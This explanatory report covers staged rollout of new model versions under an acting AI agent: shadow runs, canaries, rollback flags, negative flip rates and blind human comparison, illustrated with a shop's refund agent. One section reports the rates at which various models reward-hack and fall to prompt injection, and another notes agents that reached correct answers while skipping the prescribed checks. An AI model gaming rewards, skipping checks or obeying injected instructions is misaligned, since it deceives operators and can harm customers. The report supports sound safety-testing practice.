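# Shadow, canary and flagged rollout of a new model version under an acting AI agent

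## An acting agent, its model and the tools for releasing changes

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools and can change things outside the conversation, such as by sending a refund, editing code or closing a support ticket. The company that runs the agent, its operator, usually rents the model from a provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Every few months the operator replaces the model because a better or cheaper version has come out or because the provider is withdrawing the old one. The new version may handle the same cases differently, so the agent might, for example, send money to the wrong person.

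Operators therefore introduce a new model in stages. They first run the proposed version (the candidate) without letting it act, while the version in production (the incumbent) continues to handle the work. Later they let the candidate act on a few cases, and they keep the ability to switch back to the incumbent. Software engineers developed these techniques for ordinary web services, and some of the conditions that made them safe there do not hold for an agent.

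### One refund request, step by step

From here on, this report uses an invented example in which a shop's support agent handles 10,000 refund requests a week. The agent can refund, refuse, ask the customer for more information or escalate the case to a member of staff. Refunding and refusing count as acting, because each settles the request. Asking and escalating count as holding. Strictly speaking, asking is also an action, but it doesn't commit the shop to anything.

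Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for her $40 back. The model can reach the payment system only through the harness, the software that builds the model's prompts, runs its tools and stores its memory. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this arrangement for OpenAI's coding agent, and a refund agent can work the same way. The harness assembles a prompt from the operator's instructions, a description of the available tools and the customer's message. The model then returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, in this case to look up the order. The harness runs the look-up, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again.

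This time the output is a request to refund $40, a proposed action that the harness records before executing anything. Software outside the model then applies the policy, the operator's rules for whether a proposed action is allowed, held for a person's approval or blocked. (In reinforcement learning, "policy" instead means the rule by which a system picks its actions.) Say the shop's policy allows refunds of up to $50, holds larger ones for approval and blocks any refund above the price paid. The $40 refund is allowed, so the harness calls the payment system, logs the outcome and appends it to the prompt. The model then produces a message telling the customer that her money is on its way, and the loop ends because there is no further tool call to run.

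A loop can be far longer than this one. Bolin mentions that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. Length matters because each step feeds the next. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* that a minor early error can cascade into a high-impact action. If the first look-up fetches the wrong order, the refund that follows may be wrong even if the agent's reasoning is sound.

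The harness receives each proposed action before executing it, so it can also stop before execution. In a dry run, the harness records the proposed actions and executes none of them. A dry run of the candidate is called a shadow run if it uses live cases while the incumbent or a person does the real work, and a replay if it uses recorded past cases.

### What stays fixed when the model changes

Changing the model tends to change other parts of the agent too, although in principle the tools, the policy, the stored records and most of the harness stay the same, and customers keep sending the same kinds of request. Codex, the agent that Bolin describes, ships with instructions written for particular models, so changing the model also changes part of the prompt. A new model may also not support a setting that the old one did. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6 Astra, released in September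 2026, does not accept a custom temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. An operator who had set a low temperature to keep the agent's output steady loses that control when they switch to Astra.

The operator releases a model together with its prompt and settings. *Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities*, guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), recommends keeping a version history of the prompts, the tool permissions and the limits on what the agent may decide. A policy flag is a setting, read while the agent runs, that selects the model together with its prompt and policy. A rollback returns the agent to the incumbent setup.

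All this assumes that the operator chooses when the model changes, which depends on the name the harness uses to call it. A pinned version always refers to the same model, but the provider can point an alias at a newer one. OpenAI repointed its `chat-latest` alias in August, October and November 2026, though it steers production users towards other models. Google Cloud offers "auto-updated" aliases that move to the newest stable Gemini model. An agent that uses an alias can therefore get a new model without the operator releasing anything, and so without a shadow run or canary.

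The format of a model name doesn't reliably show whether the name is an alias or is pinned to one version. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias on Anthropic's own service, while the similar-looking `claude-sonnet-4-6` is pinned. A provider can also redirect a name that includes a version number. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash for general use on August 13, 2026. Eight weeks later, it deprecated the model and began routing requests for `gemini-3.7-flash` to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Operators therefore have to read each provider's terms, and reread them when they change.

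Behaviour can change even when an operator pins an exact model version. Anthropic keeps a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) fixed under a given name, but warns that updates to surrounding systems, such as safety classifiers and sampling logic, occasionally produce small differences in behaviour. In September 2026 OpenAI fixed a bug that had degraded how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna handled images, without changing the models' names, and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. An operator who rents the harness as well as the model has more parts that can change without notice. OpenAI began offering a harness that it runs itself that same month, and seven weeks later it changed the harness's default way of condensing long conversations.

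An operator can pin an agent to a model version only until the provider retires that version. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. OpenAI set December 10, 2026 as the shutdown date for several dated GPT-5 versions, according to a notice that a customer quoted in *Clarification needed*, a post on the company's developer forum. Until the retirement date, pinning gives the operator time to test the replacement, and the operator can still roll back to the old version.

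### Where shadow runs, canaries and feature flags come from

The photo-sharing site Flickr was an early user of dark launches and feature flags. In a dark launch, engineers run new code on the production servers before any user can see it. Kitchen Soap, an engineering blog, recounts how a Flickr homepage redesign that multiplied the calls to the databases went out smoothly because the team had launched it dark ten days before. The team then made the redesign visible with a feature flag, which Flickr's *Flipping Out* describes as a line in the configuration that determines whether the program runs the old code or the new. Engineers launched a feature by changing "false" to "true" in that line. A finer-grained version, the "flipper", worked user by user.

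Dark launches mostly showed whether the servers could handle the load. Tools such as GitHub's *Scientist* (2015) also compared the answers of old and new code. GitHub built Scientist while rewriting the code that decides who may access which repository. It runs both versions on the same live request, records any difference and always returns the old version's answer to the user. The engineers investigate each mismatch, fix its cause and repeat until none remain. Twitter's *Diffy* (2015) compares whole services and allows for responses that differ between runs of the same code, for instance because they contain the time. It sends every request to the new code and to two copies of the old. If the two old copies disagree about as often as the new code disagrees with the old, Diffy treats the difference as noise.

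Both tools need requests that can run twice without harm. GitHub uses Scientist only for operations that read data, and calls a candidate that writes to the same database "dangerous and incorrect". On one setting, Diffy filters out the kinds of web request that normally change data, because side effects "can be dangerous if replayed on production backends", as Twitter wrote in a note to the code.

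A canary release serves the new version to some users. It is named after the caged canaries that miners took underground because toxic gas would overcome the birds first. Danilo Sato's *Canary Release* (2014) describes routing a small subset of users to the new version, increasing the share as confidence grows, and routing them back if anything goes wrong. Feature flags can route users this way. Hodgson's *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)* (2017) gives the example of a random 1% of users who consistently get the new version while the team monitors the business figures for both groups.

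Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a new version that fails on 20% of requests. A canary that sends this version only 5% of the traffic limits the added failures to 1% of all requests (0.20 × 0.05), and engineers who count errors separately for each version will still see the 20% failure rate. For a simple web service, Google recommends watching error codes and response times. That choice assumes that a bad release will return errors or respond slowly. The problem must also appear soon, since Sato expects a canary to finish within minutes or hours.

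### What does not carry over to an agent

The first difficulty is repeatability. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 355 papers, observes that an agent's path through a task can vary from run to run. Given the cracked kettle case twice, the same model may refund once and ask for a photograph the other time, and a manager might accept either. Running the old version twice, as Diffy does, still helps to show how much of the disagreement is noise, but the variation is more substantial than a different timestamp in one field. Once two runs make different tool calls, they are working from different information, so a step-by-step comparison after that point means little. GitHub's goal of no remaining mismatches is out of reach, and the operator has to decide which differences matter. For the refund agent, the natural comparison is which of the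 four outcomes the model proposes and for how much money, whatever the wording.

An acting agent can also make mistakes that monitoring doesn't register as errors. When the agent refunds the wrong order, the payment system reports success and the response time looks normal. Ge and colleagues retell a case from Anthropic, whose research agent was missing information that was easy to find. The team learned of the problem from users, and it could not tell whether the cause was bad search queries, poor choice of sources or failing tools until it added detailed tracing. A shop may learn of a wrong refusal only when the customer complains, and it may never learn of a wrong refund. A canary that lasts an afternoon would miss most of these mistakes. Google advises running a canary for at least as long as one unit of work takes, and a refund request can stay open for days while the customer looks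 for a receipt.

Shadow testing also requires that repeating a request does no harm. Google warns that artificial test traffic on a billing system could end up charging real customers. Similarly, if two models both act on the kettle request, the refund agent pays the customer twice. Limiting the test to read operations, as GitHub does, would leave out the actions the operator most needs to check. The dry run includes those actions but stops once the candidate proposes one, so no second refund is paid. However, the candidate never receives the payment system's reply, so what it would have done next remains unknown unless the harness makes up a reply. Google also cautions that copied traffic can create unexpected influences between systems that share data. For example, if the incumbent has already paid the $40, a candidate that looks up the order a moment later finds a refund on it and may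 refuse a second one. The harness can prevent this by giving the candidate the order as it stood before the incumbent acted.

Flags carry over best to acting agents, but switching a flag back affects only later cases and does not recover money already sent.

### The order of stages

No standard sets the order of the steps, but published practice starts with little exposure and increases it. GitLab's *Code Suggestions Model Rollout Guide* puts a new model behind a feature flag and gives it first to the team that works on the product, then to all staff, then to customers, preferably a percentage at a time. GitLab's model suggests code to a programmer, who can ignore a bad suggestion. A refund agent acts without that check, so dry runs have to replace the testing that GitLab's staff do. AWS suggests giving the candidate 5–10% of traffic when it starts to act, which would be 500 to 1,000 requests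 a week for the shop.

| Stage | Cases the candidate gets | Who settles them | Question for the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Recorded past cases | Already settled | What would the candidate have proposed on work whose outcome we know? |
| Shadow run | Live cases | The incumbent or a person | Do its proposals match human decisions on this week's requests? |
| Policy change | The same cases, under stricter rules | The incumbent or a person | Which proposals should wait for approval before the candidate may act? |
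| Canary | A small, capped share of live cases | The candidate, within the policy | What happens once its actions are real? |
| Wider rollout | A growing share | The candidate, within the policy | Do the results hold for more customers and rarer cases? |

Replay and shadow runs can overlap, and an operator who finds no new problem in them may leave the policy unchanged. Once the canary starts, the policy flag has to be ready for a rollback.

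The policy change is in the table because a candidate can differ from the incumbent in its eagerness to act, meaning how often it acts when it could have asked, waited or handed the case to a person. Proposing a refund when staff would have asked the kettle's owner for a photograph is a premature action. Escalating a case that staff would have refunded at once is a missed action, which takes up the customer's time and some of the shop's labour but doesn't pay out money wrongly. A candidate that is right more often overall can still produce many negative flips, which are cases that the incumbent got right and the candidate gets wrong. If the candidate corrects 300 of the incumbent's mistakes in a week and makes 200 new ones, it gets 100 more cases right overall, but 200 customers get a worse answer than the incumbent would have given them.

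## Why replacing the model changes what the agent does

Replacing only the model can change what an agent does. *Why model changes are system changes*, an undated note, describes an agent whose job was to check an inbox each morning and summarise certain newsletters. It did this with GPT-5.4. With Gemini Flash 2.5 and the same harness, schedule, files, tools and prompt, it stopped at once and asked how to access the inbox, although it already had the tools to do so.

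A survey gives a rough idea of how common such failures are. In October 2026, VentureBeat, a technology news site, asked people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees whether their company had replaced the model in a production AI system during the past year while keeping the application around it. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports that 47% said yes. Of those, 70% needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering to complete the swap, and 36% needed more than a month. Only 13% described the swap as close to a configuration change. The new model performed as well as the old one or better for 55%. The other 45% either saw performance drop and had to rework the application, or went back to the original model.

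These are the respondents' own judgements, and the question covered any production system, including those that only write text. VentureBeat did not ask why the companies had swapped, so the 45% may include some that chose a cheaper model and expected it to be weaker. The percentages are also probably based on a small number of swaps. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, counted 162 enterprises that named a main agent platform in August, in what appears to be an earlier round of the same survey series. A sample of that size in October would mean about 76 swaps and a margin of error of roughly 11 percentage points on the 45%.

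Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the software company Box, told VentureBeat that engineers tailor their software to the model they start with, and that the next model may act differently. He also thinks the harness affects results more than the choice among today's leading models does. These views are compatible because a harness fitted to one model may work badly with an equally capable replacement, which is why Box tests models and harnesses in combination. PayPal ran into a similar problem with fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a company's own examples, because the company has to repeat that work for each new model.

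### The same rules with a different model

Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, tested whether an agent's instructions and memories are enough to keep its behaviour the same when the model changes. They write an agent as A = (M, Σ, P), where M is the model. Σ is what the operator carries over from one model to the next, such as a role description, memories and standing rules. P is the task and the form in which the model receives it. Changing only the model gives A′ = (M′, Σ, P). They count a difference between A and A′ as drift only if it is larger than the difference between two separate runs of the unchanged agent. Twitter's Diffy uses the same idea when it compares two copies of the old code.

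Kang and colleagues used GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma4-31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, three open-weight models that anyone can download and run. They took one scenario from each of the 12 regulated domains in PACT, a benchmark of workplace decisions, and used each scenario in eight variants, for a total of 96 items. The variants combined four levels of pressure (none, urgency, a pushy manager, or an argument that the rule doesn't apply) with two kinds of instruction (the rules alone, or the rules plus an explicit order to comply).

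Each run had three turns. The researchers first asked the model how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, then gave it the scenario and a list of options, and finally challenged its choice. A separate model, GPT-OSS-120B, rated the stated commitment from 1 to 5 and checked whether the final choice was one of the compliant options.

The carried-over material described an assistant that treated rules as non-negotiable and recorded three times when the assistant had resisted pressure to cut corners. The researchers ran every model with this material, with it again in a fresh session, and without it but with the domain's rules still in place. In a fourth condition, they added a paragraph telling the model that its infrastructure had changed but its identity and values had not. Three models each ran 96 items five times in all four conditions, for a total of 5,760 runs.

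When asked in advance, every model expressed strong or absolute commitment to the rules in every run, but their decisions differed. After the challenge, Gemma chose a compliant option in 97.1% of runs, DeepSeek in 94.5% and GLM in 93.8%. Replacing GLM with Gemma would therefore raise compliance by 3.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 6.2), and replacing Gemma with DeepSeek would lower it by 2.5 points (0.1 to 5.3). The 0.7-point gap between GLM and DeepSeek could easily be chance. Rerunning the same model changed its rate by at most 0.8 points.

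All three of these models would have given the same answer if a shop had asked whether they would stick to the refund rules. Kang and colleagues note that a more specific question, such as one about the policy for the case at hand, might distinguish between the models better, but they did not try one.

The persona and memories raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points, moving it from last to first among the three models, but made no clear difference to GLM or DeepSeek. An operator who had refined a persona and memories on Gemma could therefore lose most of their benefit by switching to GLM. The extra paragraph about an unchanged identity did not measurably help any model.

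The differences are small, and the evidence for them is weaker than 5,760 runs might suggest. Each compliance rate rests on about 480 runs of only 12 scenarios, one of the two intervals barely excludes zero, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. The models also picked from a list instead of calling tools. The results don't show that GLM and DeepSeek are interchangeable, because the interval for that pair (−1.8 to 3.5) allows a difference as large as the one between GLM and Gemma. Two models could also break the rules equally often but in different cases, which a comparison of overall rates would miss.

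### How an average can rise while cases break

The negative flip rate measures what such a comparison misses. It is the share of the incumbent's correct cases that the candidate gets wrong:

negative flip rate = negative flips ÷ all cases the incumbent gets right

Suppose the shop's staff check a week's 10,000 refund requests and find that the current model handled 9,000 correctly. Three quite different candidates could each handle 9,100 correctly.

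| Candidate | Incumbent's mistakes it corrects | Correct cases it breaks | Accuracy | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 91% | 0% |
| B | 300 | 200 | 91% | 2.2% |
| C | 900 | 800 | 91% | 8.9% |

An operator who looks only at accuracy can't distinguish two models that are equally accurate but make different mistakes. New mistakes can do more harm than old ones because the operator has had months to learn where the current model goes wrong and write rules to guard against it, and those rules may not cover the new model's mistakes.

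Real updates can look like candidate C. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of small open-weight models. On 3,000 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, Qwen 3 scored 2.1 points higher than Qwen 2.5. But of the 1,245 questions Qwen 2.5 had answered correctly, Qwen 3 answered 365 incorrectly, a negative flip rate of 29.3%. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, the rate for the same update was only 2.6% (31 of 1,196).

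The old model's accuracy probably explains part of that gap. Qwen 2.5 solved about nine in ten of the GSM8K problems but only about 42% of the MMLU-Pro questions, so some of its correct MMLU-Pro answers were presumably lucky guesses, which a new version easily gets wrong. An agent that already handles most of its cases well should be closer to the GSM8K figure, though at 10,000 requests a week even 2.6% would affect more than 200 customers.

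*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) compared long series of model versions with human decisions, which is closer to what the shop would do. Using fixed prompts, the models graded how well a passage answers a search query, on a scale from 0 to 3. Under a simple prompt, replacing Gemini 3.7 Flash with 3.8 Flash turned 2.3% of judgements from right to wrong, and replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini did so for 28.0%. Google has since made the Gemini change for customers who still request the older model.

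Yu and colleagues describe the 28.0% as a share of the older model's correct judgements. But exact agreement with the human grades fell from 56% to 36% on one dataset and from 60% to 39% on the other, and losing 28% of the correct judgements would not cause so large a fall. The figures fit if 28.0% is a share of all judgements. In that case, nearly half of the older model's correct judgements were negative flips.

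The effect depended heavily on the prompt. When Yu and colleagues used a prompt that breaks each judgement into a series of questions, the same move to GPT-5 Mini improved agreement with the human grades on both datasets, from 39% to 45% and from 50% to 51%, but it also turned 11.5% of judgements from right to wrong. The same update can therefore improve results in one harness and worsen them in another. Going back to an older version can also make correct judgements wrong. Under the simple prompt, upgrading from Llama 3 to 3.1 turned 6.7% of judgements from right to wrong, while the reverse move did so for 21.8%.

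The researchers then had Gemini 3.8 Flash classify the errors that newer versions of Gemini Flash had introduced, and they checked a sample of 50 by hand. In 18.3% of these errors under the longer prompt, the model's written reasoning was sound but its grade contradicted it, so a reviewer who read only the reasoning would have missed the error.

### Separating lasting changes from chance

Because an agent's runs vary, some flips are due to chance. To account for this, Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, asked every question 50 times. They compared GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 900 public test items: 500 graduate-level knowledge questions, 100 olympiad mathematics problems and 300 prompts with precise instructions. The requests to each model differed only in the model's name.

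An item counted as reliably better or worse if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and a statistical test showed that chance was an unlikely explanation. As a check, the old and new models' answers were shuffled 1,000 times to remove any real difference between them, and the method reported no change at all in at least 95% of the shuffles.

| Update | Test | Change in average score (points) | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
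|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
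| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Mathematics | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Instructions | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

In all nine comparisons, results got reliably better on some items and reliably worse on others. Even in the six comparisons where the average rose, results got worse on between 4.4% and 8.3% of items. These percentages are shares of all items, so they are not negative flip rates. Xu and Wu chose tests with many items that the models sometimes pass and sometimes fail, so an agent's routine work would probably show fewer changes. The test items were also single questions without tools, and all three models came from OpenAI.

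Xu and Wu also looked at what an operator would see after running each item only once per model. They drew one of the 50 answers at random for each item and model. Across the nine comparisons, this single run showed only 87 of the 202 reliable regressions as a change from right to wrong, so an operator relying on it would have missed more than half of them. It also showed 88 such changes on items that had not reliably got worse, which was about half of all the changes from right to wrong.

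The result also depends on how strictly the operator judges the output. The official software for the instruction test can score an answer strictly, or loosely after cleaning up its formatting. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the strict score fell by 3.9 points and the loose score by only 0.04, so nearly all of the decline was in exact formatting. A person reading the answers might hardly notice, but a harness that requires the refund amount in one particular format might fail to read it. The customer would then not get the refund, even though the model had made the right decision.

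### Predicting which cases will break

An operator who could predict which cases a new model will break would save a lot of work by checking only those. Sheng and Lu looked for a warning sign across five updates within model families, and treated the much larger jump from Llama 2 to Llama 3 as a separate extreme case. Their six benchmarks covered multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. They tested signs including each model's confidence in its own answer and several measures of how far the new model's probabilities or internal states had moved from the old one's. They scored each sign by the chance that it ranks a random broken case above a random unbroken one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

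No single sign predicted which cases an update would break on every test. The new model's low confidence was the best predictor on multiple-choice questions, scoring between 0.82 and 0.85 on MMLU-Pro. For programming and harder mathematics, comparing the two versions' probabilities added useful information more often, but the benefit varied from one update to the next. The old model's low confidence did not reliably predict broken cases. For the update from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, it scored 0.81 on MMLU-Pro but 0.45, slightly worse than chance, on the programming test HumanEval. Combining several signs rarely beat the best single one.

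Even the good scores depend on the operator already knowing which cases the old model gets right. When Sheng and Lu did not assume this knowledge, the new model's confidence scored only 0.59 to 0.63 on MMLU-Pro. They also used the comparison between versions to pick the riskiest 10% of cases and sent those back to the old model. In one programming test, this repaired 29% of the broken cases and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. In two other trials, accuracy did not improve because the old model failed some of the returned cases that the new one would have got right.

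Operators who rent a closed model could not use most of these signs anyway, because the signs depend on internal states and output probabilities that providers do not expose. To find the broken cases, they have to run the candidate on their own work and compare its decisions with the right ones.

### Differences in conduct

Models also differ in how often they cheat through reward hacking, which means exploiting a loophole to score well without really doing the work. If a shop rated its agent by the number of tickets closed, the agent might close tickets without resolving the problems. The safety startup Gray Swan measured reward hacking in its Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched in December 2026. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8% across 25 scenarios. The rate was 4.1% for Anthropic's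 Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The models rank differently on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as a customer's email. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, resisted it best, with attackers succeeding within 15 attempts 2.3% and 2.5% of the time, respectively. Against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, attackers succeeded 94.3% of the time. An operator whose agent reads messages from strangers may care more about this result than about the one on cheating.

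These figures can't be converted directly into a number of bad refunds, because the scenarios test what a model does when it has an opportunity to cheat, and most refund requests may not offer one. Gray Swan still argues that the cheating rate should be very close to zero, because working agents get such opportunities many times a day (quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*).

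Replacing the model can also make an agent safer. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated far less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash in Gray Swan's scenarios, so by that measure, an operator who stayed with Gemini 3.8 Flash out of caution would be keeping the riskier model.

### Legal rules on changing a model

In some fields, the law already regulates certain changes to an AI system. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, undergoes a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose. A company that makes such a change to another firm's high-risk system takes on the legal duties of a provider. A new model is not automatically a substantial modification, but the company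 would need evidence of how the system now behaves to argue that it isn't one. For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration can authorise a predetermined change control plan, which sets out the changes the manufacturer intends to make and how it will test them. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application each time. A shop's refund agent would normally fall outside both sets of rules.

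## Comparing proposed actions with human decisions in a shadow run

In a shadow run, the operator compares the candidate's proposed actions on live cases with the decisions of people who have not seen those proposals. Human judgement is already the usual standard for evaluating agents. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports that 74% of survey respondents relied on people to check their agents' output, and 52% used another language model as a judge. But checking an output is a weaker test than deciding the case independently, so much of the work in a shadow run is keeping the two decisions independent.

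### Copying the case and stopping the writes

The copy must contain everything the incumbent had when it began work: the customer's message, the order, any earlier correspondence and the date. For the cracked kettle, it includes the order as it stood before the $40 was paid out. The harness stores the copy with the candidate's model name, prompt and settings, so the operator can later tell which setup produced each proposal.

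The candidate also needs tools that can look things up without changing anything. It is safer to withhold the credentials that a refund requires than to rely on a prompt instruction not to send refunds, because the model may ignore the instruction or a prompt injection may override it.

GitHub's Agentic Workflows, a service for running agents on software projects, works this way. It entered public preview in June 2026 and gives agents read-only permissions by default (GitHub, 2026). According to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), an agent reads through one server, which permits only reading, and sends proposed changes to a second server, which only stores them. After the agent exits, other software checks the stored requests against the kinds and number of changes that the workflow's author allowed, and removes any secrets from them. Under GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification*,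 a separate component with the necessary privileges then makes the changes.

In a shadow run, the agent does everything except carry out its proposed actions. GitHub's *Staged Mode* describes a setting for this. The agent completes its analysis as usual, but GitHub skips every write and shows a preview with all the fields filled in. If the agent wants to close an issue (a bug report or request), the preview shows which issue and the closing comment. For a pull request (a proposed change to the code), it shows the title, the description and the changed lines. The setting can also be limited to one risky type of action while the others run normally.

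The refund agent's record needs the same detail. For the kettle, it would contain the action, the order number, the amount, the card, the message to the customer and the earlier look-ups. If it contained only "refund", it would match a human refund even when the candidate had picked the wrong order. The record should also show how the policy would have handled the proposal, since a $70 refund would have waited for approval. GitHub's *Safe Rollout* recommends saving predictions when the agent makes them rather than reconstructing them from logs afterwards.

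The harness must also return something to the candidate when it intercepts a write. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, the identifier its system returns to the agent confirms that the system has recorded the request, not that the change succeeded. A refund agent that mistook such an identifier for confirmation of payment would continue as if the refund had been paid. The simplest rule is to end the case when the candidate first proposes to refund, refuse, ask or escalate, and to compare only that decision.

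GitHub's "shadow evaluation" differs from a shadow run in that the agent actually writes, but to a disposable copy. GitHub's guidance describes four successive steps: reports only, staged mode, shadow evaluation and direct writes to the live system. Staged mode is enough when the main worry is the quality of the agent's decisions. The disposable copy is for problems that only real writes reveal, such as missing permissions or two runs creating the same item. The shop could use a shadow run to compare decisions and a test version of the payment system to check that refunds go through correctly.

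### Separating the proposal from the action

OpenClaw, an open-source software project, has a bot called ClawSweeper that reviews issues and pull requests and closes some of them. *clawsweeper*, the bot's documentation, describes a review lane that proposes actions and an apply lane that carries them out. In the review lane, a model reads one item and writes a report containing its decision, the evidence and a fingerprint of the item's state at the time. The model has no credentials for changing anything on GitHub, and the jobs that respond to new activity create write credentials only after the model has exited.

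The apply lane runs every 15 minutes and uses fixed rules. It fetches the live item again and drops the proposal if anything other than the bot's own comment has changed since the review. It also checks the item's author, any protective labels and whether the reason for closing is on a permitted list, which includes duplicates and requests that the current code already meets. Everything else stays open. Humans still decide whether to merge code, and OpenClaw's *pull request review flow* tells contributors that a positive result from the bot is supporting evidence, not approval.

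The recheck also matters in a shadow run, even though no action is applied. Suppose the kettle's owner writes again an hour later to say that she dropped it herself. The candidate's proposed refund was reasonable at the time, but a member of staff who decides the case that afternoon would refuse it. Counting this as a disagreement would penalise the candidate for not reading a message that hadn't been sent yet. The member of staff should therefore see the same copy of the case as the candidate did. The operator can separately count how often a case changes before the action would have run, which shows how useful a recheck would be in production.

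### Why the person has to decide blind

Someone who sees "refund $40" before deciding may only check whether a refund is defensible, without working out what they would have done themselves. Relying too heavily on a machine's output is called automation bias. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) reports that human operators accepted 85% of an AI support agent's suggestions to close a chat and 92% of its suggestions to transfer one. Some of that acceptance reflects good suggestions, but some may reflect operators letting passable ones through, and the rates don't distinguish the two. Operators also rated the results blind, which gave a separate measure of correctness.

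Hospitals hide a model's output for the same reason. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, a British hospital group ran an AI system on chest X-rays without showing the results to radiologists or other clinicians, so the system could not influence their decisions. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month trial at a children's hospital in which a model predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions. The researchers hid the predictions from clinicians and compared them with the actual lengths of stay. A shop rarely has an outcome like this to check against, because nothing that happens later proves that a refusal was right, so it has to use a human decision as the standard.

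If staff are already handling the cases, their decisions are available for comparison. If the incumbent is handling them, the shop needs staff to decide a random sample of all requests separately. The cases staff see in normal work are only those the incumbent escalated. They leave out every request it settled alone, where a more eager candidate might refuse someone the incumbent rightly refunded. At three minutes a case, 1,000 cases would take about 50 hours of staff time.

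Hiding the proposal itself may not be enough. For *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), people checked the verdicts of automated overseers that monitor agents. In one check, the label on each case ended in a code that gave away the correct answer. The annotator reported not noticing, but the researchers disclosed the problem, gave that check less weight and used meaningless labels in every later study. A refund request can similarly show the person what the incumbent did if the ticket already has the status "refunded" or a colleague has added a note thanking the agent.

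### Deciding which differences count

Two people who handle the kettle case correctly will not write the same message, and one might add a $5 voucher. It helps to compare decisions at several levels:

| Level | Same | Different |
|---|---|---|
| Act or hold | Refund and refuse (both settle the request) | Refund and ask for a photograph |
| Type of outcome | Refund and refund | Refund and refuse |
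| Target and amount | $40 and $40.00 on the same order | $40 on this order and $40 on last month's |
| Wording | Two polite confirmations | A confirmation and a message that promises a replacement |

Software can check the first three levels once it has put amounts, dates and order numbers into one format. The shop might treat amounts within a dollar as equal, but a refund on the wrong order always counts as a mismatch. A person can compare the wording, or another language model can do it if people check some of its verdicts. In the case studies in *Measuring Agents in Production*, every team that used a model as a judge also had people review the results. Some teams sent low-confidence verdicts to experts and reviewed a random sample of the rest.

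A candidate's action can match the human decision even when the candidate skipped the required checks. *One Step at a Time* (2026) tested agents on a benchmark modelled on banks' identity checks on customers. For between 31% and 49% of their correct answers, the agents had run none of the prescribed checks. A candidate that refunds the kettle without looking up the order matches the human decision this time, but it would also refund a customer who never bought a kettle. The operator should therefore also compare the recorded look-ups with those the procedure requires.

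The operator should set the matching rules before looking at the results, because someone who has seen the results may dismiss a difference as trivial when it counts against the preferred model. The rules may also need a trial. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor that ran in shadow alongside a production agent before the monitor had any power to intervene. On its first day, it flagged repeated star ratings as a sign of fabricated text, although about ten sources legitimately used the same rating field. The developers corrected the rule that day, and the monitor then raised no alarm during 26 days of observation under criteria set in advance. This is good evidence that the false alarm was gone, but weak evidence that the monitor would catch a real fault, because there may have been none to catch.

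### One thousand refund requests

Suppose the shop draws 1,000 of the week's 10,000 requests at random and staff decide each of them blind. They act in 620 cases and hold in 380. The incumbent and the candidate compare with them as follows:

| | Incumbent | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| People acted, model acted | 560 | 610 |
| People acted, model held (missed actions) | 60 | 10 |
| People held, model acted (premature actions) | 40 | 110 |
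| People held, model held | 340 | 270 |
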